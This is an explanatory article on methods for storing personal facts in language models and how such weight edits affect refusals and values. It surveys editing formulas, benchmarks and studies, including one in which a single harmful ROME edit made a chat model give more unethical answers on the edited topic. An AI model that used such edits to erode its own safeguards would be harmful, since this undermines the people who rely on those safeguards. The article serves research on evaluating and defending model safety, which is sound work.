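# How writing personal facts into a language model's weights affects its refusals and values

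## What does it mean to write a personal fact into a model's weights?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It computes these predictions using its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Training runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the predictions get closer to the real text. Developers normally freeze the weights after training, so an assistant built on the model starts each conversation in the same state, with no information about the user.

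An assistant's operator can store facts about a user as text outside the model and supply them with each question, or change the model so that the facts are stored in its weights or in a lookup table built into it. Engineers call the second approach parametric memory, because weights are also called parameters. The same weights also produce the model's refusals of dangerous requests, its treatment of different groups of people and its general manner, so a change meant to store one fact may alter those too.

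Suppose an invented user, Ines, has told her assistant that she is allergic to sesame, that her doctor is Dr. Halloran, and that last month she left her job in a bakery to drive a tram. The allergy will probably last for life, and a mistake about it could hurt her. No model could predict the doctor's name. The new job replaces an older fact that the assistant may already have stored, and it may change again.

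### Notes outside the model

The simplest way to give an assistant a memory is to save facts in a file. The assistant's software adds "Ines is allergic to sesame" to a list and puts the list before each new question in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. When the list grows too long, the software keeps it in a searchable store and fetches only the notes that look relevant. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

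When a personal fact is stored as a note outside the model and added to the prompt, the model's weights don't change. The note lasts until somebody removes it, and if a user named Ines changes jobs, updating her notes means replacing one line. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) point out in *Some Memories Must Fade* that a program can directly add, update and delete entries in an external store but not in model weights. Facts also go out of date at different rates. In their example, the fact that someone ate a bagel for breakfast is out of date by the next day, while "I work as a teacher" should hold for years. Ines's notes are added only to her own prompts, so they affect another user's answers only if the software fetches the wrong person's file.

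Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, argue that notes get diluted as a conversation grows, giving the example of an assistant that suggests crawfish étouffée to a user who has declared a shellfish allergy. *PersonaEdit* (2026) adds that every method of this sort depends on someone supplying the personal information from outside each time. Both papers propose writing the information into the weights instead.

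### A knowledge edit

Knowledge editing is a small change to a model's weights meant to alter one fact and leave the rest alone. Researchers represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for instance (Ines, works as, baker). An edit changes only the object, so (*s*, *r*, *o*) becomes (*s*, *r*, *o\**), here (Ines, works as, tram driver).

Most editing research uses public facts, and Ines's facts don't quite fit the scheme. A model trained on the web already associates the Space Needle with Seattle, and an edit that moves it to Paris has to overcome that association. Her sesame allergy has no old object to replace, so the unedited model can only guess. Only her job could have an old object in the weights, if an earlier edit put "baker" there.

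*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block that transforms the numbers representing each token (a word or piece of a word). ROME treats one such block in the middle of the stack as a store of paired keys and values. To get the key, it runs short texts ending in the subject's name through the model and averages the pattern that appears at the name's last token. It then searches for a value that makes the model complete the sentence with the new object while keeping the model's general description of the subject close to what it was. Finally, it changes one matrix of weights so that the key produces the new value, using a formula that disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

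An association written this way works in only one direction. Writing "Ines's doctor is Dr. Halloran" into the weights does not teach the model "Dr. Halloran's patient is Ines", so an operator who wants both needs two edits.

An edit lasts until someone edits the model again or restores a saved copy of the old weights, and it applies to everyone who uses the edited model. If an operator writes Ines's allergy into a single model that serves a million people, all of them get the edited model. The choice of subject also matters. To turn a user's peanut allergy into an edit, Huang and colleagues set the subject to "restaurants" and the target to "peanut-free". In a shared model, that edit could affect the answers given to anyone who asked where to eat, so an operator would have to keep a separate copy of the model, or at least a separate record of the change, for each user.

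Facts about a person also arrive over time. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes single editing, which writes one fact at a time, from batch editing, which writes several at once. Either can be sequential, meaning that each edit starts from the weights the previous edit left. Researchers usually make an edit, measure the result and restore the model before the next edit. A personal memory can't work this way, because Ines's allergy must still be there when her new job is added. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) comes closer to her case. It writes five to ten conversational facts in one batch and then tests the model on them, including with questions that combine facts or depend on dates.

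### An adapter for each user

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. At each step, the software measures how far the model's prediction was from the right answer (the loss), then uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, so each user would need their own complete copy of the model.

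Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way, and most personal adapters now use it. They freeze the original weight matrix *W*₀ and train two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, alongside it. Where the original layer turns an input *x* into *W*₀*x*, the adapted layer computes

*h* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*.

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, with *r* much smaller than *d* or *k*. *B* starts as all zeros, so the adapter does nothing until training changes *B*. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, storing only *A* and *B* for each adapted version takes about 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes.

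That makes one adapter per person practical. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) describes OPPU, a system that gives each user a private module and tunes it on that user's history. Ines's history would include some years of talk about ovens and one month about trams, and the paper lists this kind of inconsistency over time among its limitations.

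An adapter lasts as long as the operator keeps the file, and removing it brings back the original model. Removing a single fact from the adapter is harder, because all of Ines's facts share the same two sets of matrices. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh try to solve this by sending each fact to a few columns of *B* and letting each column fade at its own rate, so that the fact about breakfast can disappear while the one about the allergy stays.

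Ines's adapter doesn't affect other users as long as the server loads it only for her. It can affect any of her own answers, though, because the model adds the term *BAx* for every input, whether she asks about sesame or her tax return. Li (2026) writes in *User as Engram* that a LoRA "has no address", meaning that nothing in its design confines a fact to the questions that concern it.

### A row in a memory table

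Some newer models contain a part that does have addresses. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, add a module named Engram to the usual network. It holds a very large table whose rows are lists of numbers. As the model reads, the module takes the last few tokens and removes differences such as capital letters. It then chooses which rows to fetch with a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any short string into a row number. A gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of the fetched rows enters the rest of the computation. The gate depends on the context and drops towards zero when a row does not fit the passage.

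Cheng and colleagues built the table for general knowledge, and Li uses it as a personal memory. To store the doctor's name, the software takes the words that will call it up, such as "Ines's doctor is", and hashes their last two and last three tokens with eight functions each, which selects about sixteen rows. It changes only those rows of the model, writing numbers into them that make "Halloran" more likely as the next word. It finds these numbers with either a direct formula or a few gradient steps.

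The rows last as long as the operator keeps them, and the server swaps them in for Ines's requests. When she changes jobs, the same trigger words lead to the same rows, and new numbers replace the old ones. A row can affect an answer only where its trigger appears, so by design it should not affect other users or Ines's own questions about tax. Li also describes a single table that many users share, which works only if their facts are stored in different rows. The method needs a model that had such a table from the start of training. It also looks facts up by their wording, so a question worded differently leads to different rows.

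### Test-time training

The last way of remembering updates the weights while the model is in use. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) describes the general method, which builds a small training set from each input, takes some gradient steps on it, and answers with the temporarily updated weights.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the text of the conversation. The model reads in batches of about a thousand tokens. After each batch, it compares its next-word predictions with the actual words and takes a gradient step, which compresses what it has read into its weights. Only some of the weights in the last quarter of the layers change, and each of those layers also has a second, fixed block meant to protect what the model learned in its original training. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong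 and Mirrokni, 2025) puts the memory in a separate module, which changes more when the input is surprising and gradually forgets.

Here the model trains on everything Ines typed, and nobody picks out the three facts. If she mentions her tram job in a long conversation, the weights store that fact to whatever extent it helps predict her next words.

The operator chooses how long the update lasts. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) describes a system that restores the original weights after every answer, so an update for Ines can't affect anyone else's answers, but the model has to be updated on her facts again next week. If the operator saved her updated weights, they would be much like a personal adapter. If the operator let updates carry over from user to user, they would change the model for all users.

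### How researchers test an edit

Huang and colleagues define what an edit should do as a constraint. The edited model *f\** should give the new answer to questions about the edited fact and match the original model *f* everywhere else, so that *f\**(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every other input *x*. Since nobody can check every other input, in practice editing papers run three tests, whose names vary slightly.

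Efficacy, or reliability, is whether the model now gives the new fact, for example by completing "Ines works as a" with "tram driver". Generalization, or the paraphrase test, is whether it also gives the new fact when the prompt is reworded, as in "What does Ines do for a living?" Locality, or specificity, is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

Meng and colleagues observe that unrelated facts chosen at random are a poor check for damage from an edit, because the damage is most likely to affect similar subjects. Their CounterFact dataset of 21,919 false facts therefore includes ten prompts about similar subjects for each edit. After an edit that changes the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, for example, they look at what the model writes about Robert Millikan, another physicist. For Ines, the similar subjects might be other tram drivers or other people with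 allergies.

Personal facts also need a harder version of the paraphrase test, because people usually ask an assistant for things like dinner ideas and rarely quiz it about themselves. Huang and colleagues therefore include implicit questions, such as "What should I do this weekend?" for a user who likes hiking, and requests for product recommendations. The survey *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) adds tests of portability (whether a fact's consequences change along with it) and of how fluently the edited model writes.

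### Refusals and values live in the weights too

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of answers. Some of that material shows the model refusing requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. Products often add separate filters, but the model's own tendency to refuse is encoded in its weights, the same numbers that an edit changes or an adapter adds to. The weights also encode how the model handles race, sex and age, and the values reflected in its advice.

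To measure refusals, researchers put a set of harmful requests to the model and judge the answers. One standard set is *HarmBench* (2024), with 400 requests. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), about half are direct requests for something harmful, a quarter embed the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that it answers. With *M* requests *c*ᵢ and answers *y*ᵢ, and a judge *f* that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, it is

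ASR = (1/*M*) Σ *f*(*c*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ).

The name comes from research on people who try to break a model's safeguards, but researchers also use it when they simply ask an edited model a harmful question. The two rates may not add up to 100 per cent, since a model can respond to a harmful request with something harmless. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports them separately for that reason.

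Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the judge, the method used to label each answer. The crudest judge searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", counts any match as a refusal and treats the rest as successful attacks. This is especially risky for edited models. If an edit damages a model so badly that it repeats one word forever, the gibberish contains no stock phrase and counts as a successful attack. Many studies now use a second language model as the judge. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the judge model uses written criteria to label each answer as complying, refusing or ambiguous. An answer counts as complying if it gives the dangerous instructions after a disclaimer or within a short story, and as refusing if it discusses the topic without usable detail. The paper also tracks refusals of harmless requests.

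There is no agreed standard for attack success, however. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 studies that attack models to test them. It found that 23 borrowed an earlier definition of harm, 18 relied on an existing model and only 3 used human annotators. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. A rise measured within one paper, with the same judge before and after an edit, is much safer to interpret.

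A typical test for bias describes a situation with two people, one old and one young, without saying who did what, and asks which of them was forgetful. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that keeps choosing the old person shows a bias. Li and colleagues measure safety with two multiple-choice style tests: ToxiGen, in which the model sorts statements into toxic and harmless, and TruthfulQA, in which it picks the true answer to a question. Neither test involves refusals, so a paper can report a change in "safety" without having looked at them.

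Values in the broader sense are the hardest to measure, because questions about them have no correct answer to score against. Researchers ask open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ran a country, and have people or a judge model rate whether the replies are hostile, deceitful or otherwise alarming.

The three edit tests measure none of this. Read literally, the constraint that *f\**(*x*) = *f*(*x*) on all other inputs covers a request for a nerve agent as much as a question about Robert Millikan, but locality tests sample only facts. An editor could get Ines's new job right under every rewording, leave the other tram drivers' details unchanged, and report full marks without asking the edited model for anything it should refuse.

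## Why does changing one fact change other things the model does?

A knowledge edit changes one or a few weight matrices, which the model uses on every token of every prompt. An edit that links the name "Ines" to "tram driver" therefore also changes, to some degree, what the model computes for other names and for requests it ought to refuse. Editing formulas keep these changes small for text like the sample the editor collected beforehand, but they give much weaker guarantees for other text.

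### Keys and values in a feed-forward layer

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which then works on each token separately. In the feed-forward block, a first matrix and a simple nonlinear function turn the token's current description into a long list of numbers, which editing papers call the key, *k*. A second matrix, *W*, turns the key into another list, the value *Wk*, which the layer adds to the token's description.

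Meng and colleagues chose where ROME edits a model after a test called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements. Adding noise to the tokens of each subject's name cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original activations at one spot in the network at a time. Restoring the feed-forward output of a middle layer at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention at that token recovered only 1.6.

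The model multiplies every key by the whole of *W*, so no part of the matrix is used only for Ines. Two keys avoid interfering with each other entirely only if they are at right angles. A key with several thousand numbers allows only several thousand directions that are all at right angles to one another, which is too few for all the people, places and phrases in the model's training data, so their keys must overlap.

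### Deriving the edit

Suppose *W* already fits the old pairs of keys and values as well as any matrix can. The editor wants a new matrix, *W* + Δ, that returns the wanted value *v*∗ for Ines's key *k*∗. The change must then supply whatever the old matrix lacks:

Δ*k*∗ = *v*∗ − *Wk*∗.

Many matrices Δ would do this, so the editor picks the one that disturbs the old pairs least. Because *W* was already the best fit, the extra error that Δ causes is exactly the sum of ‖Δ*k*‖² over all the old keys. Minimising that sum under the condition above is a textbook problem with one solution:

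*W*′ = *W* + (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗)(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗).

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. *C* is the average of *kk*ᵀ over the old keys, so it shows which directions those keys usually point in. Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from a sample of Wikipedia text because nobody has the full list of old keys.

The added part is a column multiplied by a row, which is why the method has "rank-one" in its name; *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes it simply as *u*·*v*ᵀ. The column holds what the edit adds, and the row sets how much of it each input gets. For any other key *k*, the new matrix gives

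*W*′*k* = *Wk* + (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) × (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗).

The last fraction is the leak, the proportion of the edit that a given key receives. It equals 1 for Ines's own key and 0 for a key that doesn't overlap with hers, with overlap measured after adjusting for *C*. The fraction doesn't depend on the content of the new fact, so a harmless fact about sesame leaks to the same inputs, in the same proportion, as a malicious one about the same subject. The content affects only what change leaks and how large that change is.

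A small example with made-up numbers shows what *C* does. Suppose keys have two entries, Ines's key is *k*∗ = (1, 0), and another input's key is *k* = (0.6, 0.8). If *C* is the identity matrix, meaning the sample favours no direction, the fraction is 0.6, so the other input gets 60% of the change meant for Ines.

If inputs like *k* are common in the sample, so that *C* = *I* + 9*kk*ᵀ, then the inverse of *C* is *I* − 0.9*kk*ᵀ. The numerator is 0.06 and the denominator is 0.676, so the leak falls to about 9%.

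Protecting common inputs in this way shifts the disturbance towards uncommon ones. A third input has the key (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to *k*, so the sample contains little like it. With the identity matrix, this input gets 80% of the change. With the second *C*, it gets 0.8/0.676, or about 118%, which is more than Ines's own key gets. Real keys have thousands of entries, so the disturbance can spread over far more directions, and any one other input usually changes much less than in this toy example.

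A single ROME edit has a small measured effect on similar subjects. Meng and colleagues measured the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model still prefers the true answer to the newly inserted one. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the share was 83.0% before editing and 78.9% after a ROME edit. Plain fine-tuning on the new fact, which doesn't use *C* to limit the change, reduced it to 10.3%. Like ROME, a personal adapter adds columns times rows to the weights, but ordinary adapter training doesn't use *C*.

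### What this implies for harmful requests

The measurements above don't cover refusals, so this paragraph is an inference from the formula. The samples behind *C* are encyclopedia text. For MEMIT, a later method described below, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used 100,000 samples from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Such text includes articles about nerve agents, but hardly any requests to an assistant for help making one, and hardly any refusals. If the keys for those requests point in directions that are rare in the sample, the sum that the formula minimises includes almost no penalty for changes in those directions, and harmful requests would be more like the third input in the example than the second.

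Two things limit the inference. A rare key still gets little of the change if it barely overlaps with *k*∗, and that overlap has to be computed for each model. Changing a value in one layer also may not change the final answer, because many later layers contribute to it. The effect is clearer when a request contains the edited subject. If an operator stores a nut allergy under the subject "restaurants", as Huang and colleagues do, any request containing that word produces a key close to *k*∗ and gets nearly the whole change, whether the user asks where to eat or how to poison someone's meal.

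### Many facts at once

ROME writes one fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands in one batch. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods pursue the same objective. ROME insists that the new key return exactly the new value, while MEMIT treats the new pairs as further data to fit as closely as possible alongside the old ones. The solution is

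Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of *K*₁ are the new keys, and those of *R* are the gaps between the wanted and current values. *C*₀ is the average of *kk*ᵀ multiplied by a number λ, which sets how much weight the old pairs get and is typically 15,000 for GPT-J. For a single fact, this reduces to ROME's formula with 1 added to the denominator. The added 1 makes the edit slightly incomplete and shrinks the leak in the same proportion.

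MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it first searches for a vector that would make the model give the new answer when added to the internal representation of the subject's last token at layer 8. It then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the vector, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on. MEMIT reruns the model after editing each layer because every change alters the keys at later layers.

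Spreading an edit over six layers keeps the change to each matrix small, which earlier work had linked to more robust edits. Spreading alone doesn't stop the edit from affecting other inputs. If another input gets 10% of the change in each layer, it still gets 10% of the total.

The output for any key *k* contains a fraction of every new fact's change, so the leaks from separate facts add up. As a rough illustration, suppose 100 facts each make an equally large change, and 1% of each change leaks into the output for some input. If all the changes point in the same direction, the leaks add up to one whole edit. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel and add up to about a tenth of an edit.

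When MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in one batch, 98.9% of the edits succeeded, but the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model preferred the right answer fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on both measures, the level expected by chance. ROME's results had begun to decline by 32 edits.

Personal facts make the overlap worse because they share a subject. MEMIT, like ROME, takes a fact's key from the subject's name, so Ines's allergy, doctor and job would get nearly identical keys. A matrix can return only one value per key, so if the keys were exactly the same, the best fit would be roughly the average of the three values, with each fact at about a third of its strength. *EAMET* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) derives the general result that the value returned for one fact is a mixture of the values for all of them, weighted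 by how much their keys overlap. They edited 10,000 facts from the question-answering dataset zsRE into three models with 7 billion weights each. With MEMIT and the other existing methods, accuracy declined clearly as the number of facts per subject rose. Their own method searches for similar values for facts with similar keys, and its accuracy held steady.

Writing facts into a model one after another damages it more slowly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT repeatedly to GPT-J. The scores for similar subjects declined throughout, and then the model broke down altogether as the distance between the edited layers and the original ones jumped. In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 facts one at a time into Llama-3-8B and tracked its scores on four general tests of language and knowledge. The scores collapsed by about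 400 edits with ROME and 800 with MEMIT.

Three facts about Ines are far below that range. An operator who wrote three facts per user into one shared model would reach 400 edits with the 134th user. A private copy of the model would take far longer to reach 400, but it would receive only closely related facts, and Lyu and colleagues note that their datasets don't control how related successive facts are.

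### Ripples that should happen and ripples that shouldn't

Editing one fact in a model can change its other answers. These changes are called ripple effects, and some are intended. After an edit adds that Ines is allergic to sesame, the model should stop recommending hummus to her, since hummus contains sesame paste. If an edit changes her job from baker to tram driver, the model should stop assuming that she gets up at three in the morning to light the ovens. Other ripple effects are errors, such as saying that her sister has the allergy or that other bakers work in public transport.

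Portability tests check whether a model also gets the consequences of an edited fact right. Dai and colleagues ran one on six models using Wiki-recent, a set of 1,266 recent facts. The best method on each model got the edited fact right 93 to 97% of the time, but the best portability score on each model was 52 to 58%. Even these scores overstate the effect of the edits, because one method that failed to insert any of the facts into LLaMA2-7B still scored 35% on portability. Other benchmarks use multi-hop questions, which a model can answer only by combining the edited fact with another one.

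The usual tests for drift in nearby facts are CounterFact's prompts about similar subjects and zsRE's unrelated questions, all of which were written in advance. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EVK-Bench to test for drift that those questions miss. Before its first layer, a model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. EVK-Bench adds small random noise to the embeddings of a factual prompt, either for the subject, the relation or every token. The noisy prompt no longer corresponds to any exact wording, but it stays close to the original fact. The benchmark uses three noisy versions of each of 2,000 CounterFact prompts, for 6,000 test points, and needs no human labels.

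A noisy prompt has no right answer, so Liu and colleagues compare the edited model with the original. Embedding stability is the cosine similarity between the two models' final internal states, where 100 means the states point in exactly the same direction. Text stability is the same comparison on 5,000 ordinary prompts related to the edited facts. The table gives their results for LLaMA3-8B after 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit is a null-space method, meaning it allows changes only along directions the old keys barely use.

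| Method | Similar subjects still right (%) | Embedding stability | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| MEMIT | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| AlphaEdit with EVK-Align | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

AlphaEdit beats MEMIT by seven points on written questions about similar subjects but does no better on embedding stability. A method can therefore look much safer on the written questions without disturbing the surrounding embedding space any less.

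Liu and colleagues propose a remedy, EVK-Align (last row). While the editor searches for a change that produces the new answer, EVK-Align also runs noisy versions of the prompt and penalises any shift in the model's next-word predictions for them. Across three models, it raised stability scores by 0.4 to 1.8 points over AlphaEdit alone, and scores for similar subjects by two to three points. A stronger penalty protects similar subjects more but makes the edit itself slightly less reliable, including when the prompt is reworded.

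EVK-Bench's stability scores show that an edit changed something else in the model, but not whether the change was harmful. The same drop in score could come from slightly different wording or from a false statement about another person. All the noisy prompts are also close to factual statements, so the benchmark doesn't measure changes in how the model decides whether to refuse. Existing methods could compare the model's internal states on harmful requests before and after an edit.

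### The old fact often survives

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether editing a model replaces the old fact with the new one, as the word "editing" suggests. They made thousands of edits to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) with the editing methods ROME and MEMIT. They then trained a single mask, which sets some of the weights in the edited layer to zero, to restore the original answers while removing few weights and leaving the model's other behaviour alone. Finally, they applied the mask to edits not used in training.

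After a mask removed 4.5 to 15.3% of the edited layer's weights, the models again preferred the original answer for 68 to 82% of the unseen edits, up from almost none. The mask contains no information about those facts, so the old answers must still have been somewhere in the network. The unseen edits had new subjects but used the same ten relations as the training edits, so the result doesn't show that one mask would work for any kind of fact.

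Holmov and colleagues also traced how an edit makes the model give the new answer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit makes the edited layer add a signal for the new answer about 35 times as strong as usual. Attention blocks in later layers then copy this signal in preference to everything else, while the later feed-forward blocks process the old fact much as before. When a mask that removes certain weights was active during editing, ROME's success rate dropped from 98% to 38%, so most edits depend on those weights. The effect was much weaker in LLaMA-3.2, where the edited layer's signal grew only modestly and the surge in attention came several layers later.

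An edit that overrides the old answer only when the subject's name appears leaves that answer in place for questions that reach it another way, which would explain the poor portability scores. There is also a second reason to expect side effects, beyond the leak in the formula. If later layers give too much attention to the token where an edit fired, they may give too little to the rest of the prompt, including any harmful request, though this last step is an inference. The direct evidence is of general damage, which varies by model. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and to over a million in extreme cases. In LLaMA-3.2, perplexity rose from 9.46 to 9.59.

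Holmov and colleagues replaced facts that the models had learned in their original training. Ines's old bakery job would be in the weights only because of an earlier edit, and earlier edits seem to be much more fragile than facts from training. After Lyu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to write 2,000 facts into Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the first 100 had fallen by 53%. An operator who kept updating a user's facts this way could erase the stored allergy while adding the new job.

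## Do ordinary factual edits weaken refusals?

A direct test would be to write a few ordinary facts about someone like Ines into a model and count how many harmful requests it refuses before and after. A narrow search of preprints on factual editing and model safety found no study that does this, though one may exist.

None of the closest studies both made ordinary edits and measured refusals. Several edited ordinary facts or opinions into a model but measured something other than refusals. Another tested an edited model on harmful questions, but the edit itself contained harmful content. Together, they suggest that a single ordinary edit has little effect on refusals on unrelated topics. They don't establish what hundreds of edits would do, and they show that the usual editing tests could miss any damage.

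### Up to a thousand harmless edits

In 2024 Li and colleagues concluded that even dozens of edits can compromise a model's safety. They used Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, both the base versions and the chat versions, which were further trained to follow instructions. They wrote false but mostly harmless facts from CounterFact into each model one at a time and tested it after 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 edits, and with some methods after 500 and 1,000. These edits are more like facts about a user's job or doctor than anything dangerous.

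Li and colleagues based their safety claim on ToxiGen, with 940 statements, and TruthfulQA, with 817 questions meant to elicit common misconceptions. They describe this as a check on how edited models handle malicious prompts, but neither test measures whether a model would still refuse such prompts.

The table shows their results for the chat version of Llama-2 after ROME edits, alongside its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

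| ROME edits | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2 | 30.2 | 51.8 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 29.2 | 52.0 |
| 10 | 45.8 | 29.6 | 50.8 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 29.1 | 48.7 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 49.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 29.7 | 51.4 |

After 100 edits, the model gets almost nothing right on MMLU, yet both safety scores are within a point of where they started. This can happen because MMLU here requires the model to write out its choice, while for the safety tests the software compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers. Even a model that can no longer write a sentence therefore gets a safety score.

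Some safety scores even rose. After 100 ROME edits, the base version of Mistral went from 42.5% to 56.7% on ToxiGen, while its MMLU score fell from 62.3% to zero. Li and colleagues suspect that scores rise because the edits have destroyed the model's stored knowledge, and their results support this. The broken models repeatedly score either 43.33% or 56.67% on ToxiGen. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if each model gave every statement the same label, "toxic" in some cases and "harmless" in others. The unedited Llama-2 chat model scores 51.8%, which is worse than always giving the more common label, so ToxiGen can't reveal much about lost safety.

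The best support for the claim comes from MEMIT. After 100 MEMIT edits, the Llama-2 chat model's MMLU score had barely changed (44.9%), but its TruthfulQA score had fallen from 30.2% to 24.7%, or about 45 more wrong answers out of 817. General damage doesn't explain that drop. However, TruthfulQA measures the ability to pick true answers over popular false ones, which is a different skill from declining a dangerous request.

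The results also depend on the editing method. MEND, which uses a separately trained network to compute the weight change, left the chat model's safety scores almost unchanged after 1,000 edits.

Some of the collapse under ROME may come from a bug in its code. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, editing in certain single facts ruined the model, even on the first edit, and moved the weights about a thousand times as far as a normal edit did. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced this kind of collapse to the original ROME code. With a corrected version, GPT-J kept its general abilities through 5,000 edits in a row. Li and colleagues used a public toolkit, EasyEdit, and if its version of ROME had the same bug, the bottom rows of the table partly reflect it.

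Making 20 or fewer edits with ROME or MEMIT, roughly the scale of one user's facts, changed neither safety score for the Llama-2 chat model by more than about three points.

### One harmful edit

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, made a single ROME edit to the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama-2. They then asked it other harmful questions on the same topic, along with 150 from other topics, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was unethical. Unlike Ines's facts, the edits carried harmful content, so the study tests what happens when somebody writes something dangerous into a model.

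The table shows the percentage of unethical answers before and after the edit. The last row gives the simple means across the six topics.

| Topic of the edit | Same topic, before | Same topic, after | Other topics, before | Other topics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news and propaganda | 30.1 | 66.0 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| Technology for weapons | 35.3 | 74.3 | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| Conspiracy theories | 19.5 | 67.3 | 38.7 | 37.3 |
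| Hate speech | 24.6 | 53.4 | 35.4 | 38.1 |
| Cruelty and violence | 30.7 | 52.5 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Controlling learners' thoughts | 30.7 | 38.4 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| Average | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.4 | 33.8 |

On the edited topic, the rate of unethical answers doubled on average. On other topics it rose by about two percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from noise in this study. In a similar experiment by Hazra and colleagues using MEMIT, the unedited model gave unethical answers to 33.3% of the conspiracy questions, compared with 19.5% in the table above. Both figures are for the same model before any editing, so the gap must come from something else, perhaps a different selection of questions.

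They also report that 12.5% of the answers on other topics changed from acceptable to unethical after the weapons edit. It follows from their numbers that about 10.4% changed in the opposite direction, so the net increase in unethical answers was about 2 percentage points.

They repeated the test on a broader set of harmful questions covering ten subjects, such as history, medicine and mathematics. When they edited one subject and tested on the others, the average rate rose from 21.9% to 22.2%. Individual results varied a good deal. An edit in education raised the rate on other subjects by 9.5 points, while an edit in science lowered it by 4.6.

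The same procedure gave erratic results on other models. In Google's Gemma model with 7 billion weights, the rate of unethical answers rose from 4.2% to 36.2% after one edit about conspiracy theories, but fell from 37.3% to 8.5% after one about weapons. On Mistral, the rate of unethical answers for fake news halved. So even a deliberately harmful edit doesn't reliably weaken a model's safeguards.

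An operator who tested an edited model only on MMLU, a benchmark of general ability, would have missed these changes. The unedited Llama-2 model scored 46.86%, and the edited versions for which Hazra and colleagues report scores got between 46.61% and 46.85%.

A harmless ROME edit, such as one recording Ines's sesame allergy, leaks in the same proportion as a harmful edit about the same subject. But the allergy edit pushes the model towards meals without sesame, while Hazra and colleagues' edits pushed it towards harmful answers. If one harmful edit barely affects harmful questions on other topics, one harmless edit will probably affect them even less.

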